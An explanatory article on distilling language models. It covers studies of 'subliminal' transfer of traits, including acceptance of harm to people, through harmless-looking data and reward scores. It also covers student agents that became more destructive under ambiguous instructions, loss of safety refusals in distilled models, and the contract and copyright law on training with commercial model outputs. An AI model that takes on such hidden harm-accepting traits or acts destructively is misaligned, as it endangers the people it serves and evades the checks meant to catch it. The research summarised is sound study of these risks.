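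Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artefact of LoRA, which would be reassuring for developers who train all the weights, but other results may leave room for doubt. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't reveal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found it in a base model with only 160 million parameters, where its strength varied widely with the settings used to train the teacher.

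A teacher model that loves wolves can pass this trait to a student through numbers because the trait slightly changes which number the teacher picks next. A teacher that loves wolves and one that loves owls would usually write the same digit. The few places where they would differ are called divergence tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which leaving these tokens out of training removed most of the effect. To reproduce the teacher's choices at these tokens, the student has to shift its internal activity in the direction that produced them in the teacher, and this shift also makes it talk about wolves.

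This explanation suggests that the two models need similar internals, and the original effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports failed attempts to pass on a liking for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and OLMo in both directions. A Qwen student of a dog-loving OLMo teacher named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. A developer whose teacher and student come from different companies might conclude there is nothing to worry about.

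More recent work makes that conclusion doubtful. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions research in which traits did pass between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Ordinary alignment data covers a much broader range than number sequences.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested something closer to normal distillation. Using 22 short scenarios, they trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people for the sake of its task and another to avoid such harm. Both copies then answered science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. The students trained on these correct, harmless answers and then took ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between reaching an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people.

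The student Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model from a different family, scored 51.5% and 28.1%. About 2% of the tokens were divergence tokens, often on ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out narrowed the gap from 27.7 points to 19.6 for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. The gap also remained when another model rewrote the answers.

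These teachers had extreme attitudes by design, and two off-the-shelf teachers would probably differ less. The effect was also weaker with Mistral teachers, and Granite picked up almost none of their attitudes. Still, neither a person nor a filter checking for dangerous content would have flagged anything in the data.

On-policy distillation doesn't avoid the problem, even though the student writes every word. When the two Qwen teachers only scored students' answers, Granite avoided harm 42.5% of the time with the cautious teacher and 33.4% with the harm-accepting one. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a trait can pass through a judge model's scores alone. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between two judges' rewards. Transfer also failed for some traits and some students, so the danger is hard to predict in any given case.

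A student model that acts on a user's behalf could inherit traits with more serious consequences than a preference for a particular animal. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student agents on filtered data from teachers with destructive habits. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and by 20.0 in another, with large differences between training runs. The students still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions but became more destructive when their instructions were ambiguous.

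### Whether safety behaviour survives

Bad attitudes can pass to a student through harmless data, and Gudibande and colleagues found that good behaviour can pass too. Their students wrote less toxic text than the original LLaMA and learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT does. The researchers saw this as an advantage of imitation, since OpenAI had already paid for the safety training. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude without permission, says that models made this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards".

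Neither claim has much evidence behind it. The 2023 result comes from one benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, which measures offensive language and has little to do with weapons or hacking. Anthropic gives no measurements to support its claim.

The claims also concern different data. People posted all sorts of conversations on ShareGPT, presumably including some in which ChatGPT refused. The campaigns Anthropic describes targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, and a dataset of successful answers on those subjects would contain few refusals to copy. LLaMA also had no safety training to lose, whereas many student models today start with some. Commercial models may also rely partly on a separate filter that checks requests and answers. A student model can't inherit that filter, though it could learn from the refusals the filter causes.

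Newer experiments mostly support Anthropic's expectation for students that see only useful answers. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made several families of models better at those tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers used only LoRA, but expect the same result with full training. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning about when to treat groups of people differently, but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. The researchers had to restore those limits with further training.

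*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained LLaMA-3 8B on answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model. Meditron failed to refuse 14% of 50 harmful medical prompts, while LLaMA failed to refuse 78% before the training and 94% after it. The test is small, however, and Meditron was a strange choice as an example of a safe model, because a second measure in the same test counted violations in 66% of its answers, compared with 46% for LLaMA before the training.

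Other results are mixed. The distilled reasoning models in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* revealed private information in 49.7% of one set of attacks, compared with 96.5% for instruction-tuned models. But they also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5%. *SafeSteer* (2026) shows that distillation need not cause such over-refusal. It used on-policy distillation to pass on caution about dangerous requests from a teacher that refused nearly every request, including harmless ones. The students still answered the harmless requests in the test.

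Safety has several parts, and a teacher can affect one without consistently affecting another. In Tang and Yen's experiment, the teacher's attitude changed how students weighed a goal against a risk to people, but had no consistent effect on how often they refused harmful requests. A developer who ran only the usual refusal tests would have missed the change.

Tests of released models show a similar unevenness, though they are weak evidence about distillation. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build a working exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than US models did. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said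 in a joint advisory that Z.ai was one of the companies that had distilled American models.

Distillation is not the only possible cause of these gaps, since Z.ai chose its own safety training and CAISI tested the US models with their extra filters on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that filters may also limit what a student can learn. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, helped with hacking tasks without refusing but did much worse at them than the best US models. The Decoder's hypothesis is that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so any copied data would contain few of Claude's answers to them. If this is right, a student can lack both its teacher's hacking skill and its teacher's tendency to refuse hacking requests.

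Tang and Yen tried two kinds of safety training, after distillation, on students of the harm-accepting teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples made the students less likely to avoid harm, while training on preference pairs made them more likely to avoid it. The preference-trained students were still less cautious than students of the unmodified teacher after the same training.

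## Whether outputs of commercial models may be used

Developers who have found a good teacher model still need to know whether they may use its outputs. Suppose a student pays for OpenAI's API and uses it to have a ChatGPT model answer 50,000 questions she wrote. She publishes the questions and answers under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the material. A company downloads her dataset, fine-tunes an open-weight model on it and sells the result as a customer-service chatbot.

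Contract law, copyright law and the dataset's licence all affect whether the company may use the outputs, and people often confuse them. A contract binds people to what they have promised, while copyright gives the owner of a text rights against everyone, even people who promised nothing. The licence is permission from the student, who may have had little right to grant it. US law matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic apply Californian law to customers outside Europe.

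### The clause on competing models

In its terms of 14 March, OpenAI (2023) told customers not to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Its current consumer terms, the *Terms of Use* (2026), have almost the same clause, as do its *Europe Terms of Use*. Separate business terms cover the API, and a 2025 version of these has the same ban with certain exceptions.

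Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training a competing model, unless Anthropic expressly approves. Customers also may not support anyone else's attempt to do so.

Other providers' clauses vary in how much they cover. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, collected these examples from 2023 and 2024:

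| Provider and product | What users may not do |
|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Use the service to develop models that compete with it |
| Microsoft, AI services | Use the services or their data to create, train or improve any other AI service |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Use outputs to create or improve other foundational generative models |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Use outputs to improve any other large language model |
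| Cohere, Aya Expanse | Generate synthetic data for commercial purposes, including training |

Microsoft's clause would cover a company that trained a spam filter on Copilot's answers, even if Microsoft didn't sell one. OpenAI's clause covers only models that "compete", a word its consumer terms don't define. The company in the example could argue that its chatbot doesn't compete because it only answers questions about late parcels. OpenAI could reply that it sells models to businesses for that purpose.

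Indirect use is even harder to classify. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to make training data for a small model that converts PDFs to clean text. The developer runs the small model on a large collection of documents and trains another model from scratch on the result. Lambert asks whether this final model is distilled from GPT. Its training data need not include any of GPT's answers, but the developer used those answers to build the tool that produced the data.

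These clauses are usually part of a valid contract. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) found that all 86 generative AI tools they examined came with terms. US courts treat such terms as contracts even though hardly anyone reads them. According to Henderson and Lemley, most courts require only that the website give users reasonable notice. The student in the example has therefore almost certainly agreed to OpenAI's terms.

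So far, providers have mostly responded to breaches by closing accounts. At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had sought money or a court order to enforce its terms. Lambert describes the ban on training competing models as largely unenforced.

A lawsuit for damages might not be worth much either. Anthropic's commercial terms limit each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. A customer who spent $5,000 on Claude and trained a successful rival on its answers would apparently owe at most $5,000. The terms also let Anthropic seek an injunction, a court order to stop, which would be a more serious threat.

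### A company that only downloads the data

The company in the example made no promise to OpenAI when it downloaded the student's dataset. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that OpenAI's terms apply only to the person who generated the answers, not to anyone who later obtains the data. Hartford builds open models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, agree. They note that courts have sometimes applied contract terms to people who later acquire a physical object or a copy of a program. But OpenAI attaches no such terms to the text it returns, and says it doesn't own that text.

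The company may well have its own OpenAI account, though, in which case the exact wording of the terms matters. The 2023 clause covered "output from the Services", which could include answers that OpenAI had given to someone else. The 2026 consumer terms define "Output" as what users receive in response to their own inputs, so under that definition an account holder could train on the student's answers without breaking the clause. Anthropic's clause is about accessing Claude to build a competitor, so downloading a file of Claude's answers wouldn't obviously break it either. But a court could read these clauses more broadly.

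The company's position would be weaker if it had asked the student to collect the answers. Henderson and Lemley thought that someone who ran queries on a competitor's behalf probably wouldn't break the usual terms, because providers generally didn't restrict the sharing of outputs. This is doubtful for Claude, because Anthropic bans supporting other people's attempts. A student who collected Claude's answers at the company's request could be in breach of contract, and the company might face a claim for inducing the breach.

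### Who owns a chatbot's answer

Copyright would give a provider much more power than a contract, since it applies even to people who never agreed to the contract. But US copyright law requires a human author. In March 2023 guidance, which Henderson and Lemley discuss at length, the US Copyright Office gave the example of a user who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect the poem to sound like Shakespeare, but the model determines the rhymes, words and structure. The Office compared such a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist and concluded that nobody has copyright in the poem. In a January 2025 report, it again found that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors.

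Human contributions to a work can still qualify for copyright protection. For example, the US Copyright Office registered a graphic novel with AI-generated pictures as a compilation but refused to protect the individual pictures.

The answers in the student's dataset therefore probably belong to nobody. She may own the questions if they are original enough, but a question like "What is the capital of France?" is not. She may also have a limited right in her selection. In 1991 the US Supreme Court decided that an ordinary telephone directory involved too little creativity for copyright, and a file of everything a model returned has a similar problem. Her claim would be stronger if she had hand-picked the 1,000 best answers, but it would cover only the selection, so others could still copy individual answers. The European Union has a separate right that protects some databases without requiring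 creativity, so the outcome there could be different.

In its consumer terms, OpenAI tells users that they own the output and transfers its rights, "if any", to them. A contract can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise, so the main effect is that OpenAI gives up any claim of its own.

Other copyright owners could still bring claims against the company. Models occasionally reproduce passages from their training data, and a novelist keeps the rights to a paragraph that a chatbot repeats. Saved conversations also carry a risk because they include prompts from many users, who may own what they typed. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers if someone claims that Claude's outputs infringe their rights, provided the customer followed the terms. A company that found the outputs in a public dataset wouldn't have that protection. Newman and Sawicki found that ordinary users don't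 have it either, despite what well-known providers publicly suggest.

### A contract in place of copyright

A provider that doesn't own its model's answers has to rely on its contract to control them. A contract claim may fail even against the student, who agreed to the terms. Contract claims come under state law, and federal copyright law overrides (lawyers say "preempts") state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name.

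US appeals courts disagree about how far copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a software licence that banned commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract isn't equivalent to copyright because it affects only the people who agree to it. Several other circuits follow this approach.

The Second Circuit took a different view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans write down song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that Genius was using a contract claim to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost exactly the same situation, because a model provider also tries to control the use of text it doesn't own.

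A 2024 ruling in California went further, rejecting claims that X, formerly Twitter, brought against Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts by X's users. Judge Alsup rejected them partly because X was trying to set up a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had created. He also objected that terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people would leave no room for fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

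Henderson and Lemley conclude, partly because of competition law, that bans on building competing models are the AI terms of use most likely to fail in court. A court once refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred customers from competing for 99 years.

Their prediction is reasonable but far from certain. A court that follows *ProCD* could enforce the clause, and one district judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. The Genius case also differs because Genius wanted to stop Google from displaying the same words, while OpenAI could say that it lets customers copy and publish answers and objects only when they use them to build a competitor. Henderson and Lemley accept a similar argument for some rules against harmful use, but they think it is weaker for rules that restrict competition.

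It may take a long time to find out who is right, because OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to private arbitration, which sets no precedent for the courts. They also have reasons to avoid a public test. A win could help websites that accuse AI companies of collecting data in breach of the sites' terms, while a loss would show publicly that the clause didn't work.

### What the Apache label adds

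People can only license rights that they have. By choosing Apache 2.0, the student gives the company a license to her questions and to whatever rights she has in the selection. If nobody owns the answers, the company doesn't need permission to use them. But she can't waive OpenAI's contract claim against her, or license a novelist's paragraph that the model repeated.

Hartford says that outputs can be released under an Apache or MIT licence and that others may then use them freely, even to train competing models. This is mostly right about OpenAI's contract, but the company is free to use the outputs because it never agreed to OpenAI's terms. It would be nearly as free to use them if the student had published the answers without a licence.

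The licence label would matter more if a court decided that model outputs could have copyright after all. OpenAI's 2023 terms transferred its rights in outputs to users only if they complied with the terms, and Anthropic's commercial terms still have this condition. A student who broke the terms while collecting answers might then have no rights to license to others. OpenAI's current consumer terms no longer attach this condition to the transfer.

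In the example, the company's use is probably lawful in the United States, but it would be much riskier legally if the company's own employees had generated the answers. A dataset's label often omits or misstates such facts, because people re-upload material with the original terms changed or missing, and some supposedly human-written datasets contain undeclared chatbot answers. The company should therefore find out who generated the answers, under which terms, and where the questions came from.

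### Caution, and a move to open-weight teachers

Early developers of student models were cautious. The Stanford team limited Alpaca to academic research. The Vicuna Team offered its online demo for non-commercial use only, citing restrictions from Meta's licence for LLaMA, OpenAI's terms for generated data, and ShareGPT's privacy practices. It asked people to report any violations and did not release the 70,000 ShareGPT conversations.

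The Vicuna Team might have been more cautious than the contract required, since ShareGPT's users, not the researchers, had obtained the answers. But the team had presumably accepted OpenAI's terms when it used GPT-4 to evaluate the model, and the clause then in force covered "output from the Services" without limiting this to a customer's own output. The team released Vicuna's code under Apache 2.0, a permissive license, so someone who saw only that label could have wrongly assumed they were free to sell the model.

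Companies have made different choices about distilling rival models. ByteDance's founder reportedly banned its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Several smaller Chinese companies have since overtaken ByteDance's models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, according to an exchange Lambert quotes from the trial between Musk and OpenAI.

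Many developers now use open-weight teachers for at least some of their data, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. A developer that runs the teacher on its own computers doesn't need an account that a provider could close, but it still has to read the licence, as the clauses for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Llama 2 and Aya Expanse show.

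Meta's licences also changed between versions. Llama 2's licence barred developers from using its answers to train other models, such as Qwen or Olmo. The Llama 3.1 licence of July 2024 dropped this ban but required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any derivative model, including any model they train on Llama's outputs and then distribute. A team that mixes answers from several teachers therefore needs to record which model version produced each one, because a few thousand Llama answers could subject its model to the naming rule.

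Open-weight licences may be as hard to enforce as the terms of commercial services. A provider normally enforces such a licence by threatening to withdraw permission to use something protected by copyright. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, because an automated process sets them, not a person. Meta makes people accept its licence before they download Llama from the official source, so it could still bring a contract claim against them. But someone who gets an unofficial copy may never have accepted the licence.

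### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

The dispute became much more public in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of breaching its terms and regional restrictions. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract over 16 million exchanges from Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

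The three companies collected very different amounts of data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are an eighth as many as the examples in OpenThoughts, a dataset that university researchers and others published for anyone to use. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be a huge alignment dataset. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

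Anthropic says that some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. If so, DeepSeek was buying AI labels, much as Ai2 did when it paid for GPT-4o's ratings. The differences were the scale, the false accounts and the fact that Anthropic doesn't sell to companies in China.

Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with high confidence, partly from data about the requests, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Stan reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba's Qwen operation of a larger effort, with 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts, and that the accusation led to American threats of sanctions. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions and trade blacklisting.

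The US government had already begun to act. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critical account from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a memorandum of 23 April in which the White House accused foreign entities of industrial-scale distillation, called for companies and government to share information about it, and acknowledged that distillation also has legitimate uses. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation.

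None of this makes ordinary distillation illegal. A Reuters investigation from November, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), says the practice is legal and common elsewhere. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to industry. The documents show the Chinese government encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper, without telling companies to use American models.

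Many of the cases resemble early American projects. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built a set of 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alpaca's dataset was almost five times as large. If the Shanghai project broke OpenAI's terms, it did so in roughly the same way as many Western projects. The researchers described their method in a published paper.

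At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned their Chinese counterparts that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. American officials regard distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

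Training on a model's answers is probably not "theft" in the legal sense. Copyright probably doesn't protect the answers, and trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering. According to Fudan's account, there was still no clear precedent in May 2026 on whether distilling a competitor's outputs infringes its intellectual property. Using false accounts is easier to condemn, because a company can generally decide whom to serve, even if it has no rights in the text it sends them. Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, customers with lawful access to a website don't commit a computer crime just by breaking its terms, but the ruling is much less help to someone who obtained access by deception.

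### Should providers be able to forbid it?

Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and that laboratories routinely use it on their own models. But Anthropic objects that competitors can use it to get abilities for a fraction of the time and money it took to develop them. If everyone could do this freely, companies would have less reason to pay for the original research. The Fudan report gives this as a motive for the American campaign, since training a leading model can now cost billions of dollars.

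Anthropic's second argument concerns national security. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to keep a lead in AI, and distillation could help Chinese companies catch up with fewer chips. Anthropic also warns that copied models will lack its safeguards, which is plausible for student models trained only on useful answers.

Neither argument clearly justifies the clause as it stands. The security argument is mainly about foreign laboratories, but the clause applies equally to a military laboratory and to a small American company that wants a cheaper chatbot. A law could deal with foreign laboratories directly. Henderson and Lemley prefer legislation for this reason, though they admit that weaker terms would leave companies with fewer ways to stop harmful uses.

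Critics also accuse the providers of hypocrisy, because AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, usually without permission, and defend this as fair use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes the mocking response to Anthropic's announcement and points to the $1.5 billion the company had agreed to pay authors a few months earlier. That settlement was about books Anthropic had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The court had treated training on lawfully acquired books separately, as something that might well be fair use. So the comparison doesn't excuse using false accounts, but it weakens a provider's claim that nobody should learn from its model's lawfully obtained answers.

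Lambert, writing in Interconnects, wants to separate distillation from abuse of access. In Lambert's view, getting around a provider's controls or extracting reasoning it chose to hide should count as "jailbreaking or abuse". Training on the answers a service normally returns is standard practice among startups and academics. If politicians treat the two as the same, they could create legal risks for anyone who uses Chinese open-weight models, which many American researchers depend on. Lambert thinks building replacements that people wanted to use would take at least six months.

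This distinction is useful because a provider's control over who uses its service and how is easiest to defend in law. But it doesn't address Anthropic's complaint about cost. If MiniMax had bought all 13 million exchanges openly, it would have learned just as much from Claude. Someone who accepts Lambert's distinction has to accept that kind of competition or explain why the provider deserves a right that copyright law doesn't give it.

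Lambert also repeats an argument by Kevin Xu, who writes about technology investment, that distillation may help the leading American companies. If Chinese companies depend on copying, they may never learn the methods needed to take the lead, and cutting them off could force them to learn. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work in their own field. ByteDance's experience is a reason to doubt Xu's argument, since the company gave up distillation and fell behind, at least for a while.

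The technology writer Ben Thompson goes much further than Lambert. Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, quotes Thompson's proposal for a US law that would declare the collection of training data fair use and ban terms that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Thompson argues that distillation is almost impossible to stop because it only requires asking a model questions. The law would protect AI companies from copyright claims and in return let others build on what their models had learned.

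The bargain is fairer between AI companies than the current arrangement, in which each can train on the public's writing and forbid others to train on its model's answers. But it offers nothing to the people whose writing trained the first model. A clear ban on clauses that forbid such training would still help small developers who currently can't tell whether the clauses are enforceable. Newman and Sawicki cite earlier research in which terms deterred people even when they had no legal force, and suggest penalties for companies that overuse one-sided terms. Their proposal isn't specifically about distillation, but the same reasoning applies to a startup that can't afford to test OpenAI's clause in court.

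Even under Thompson's law, a provider could make distillation difficult by charging more, limiting the number of requests or hiding the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorised distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers. If that works, developers could have the right to train on a commercial model's answers and still get better results from an open-weight teacher.
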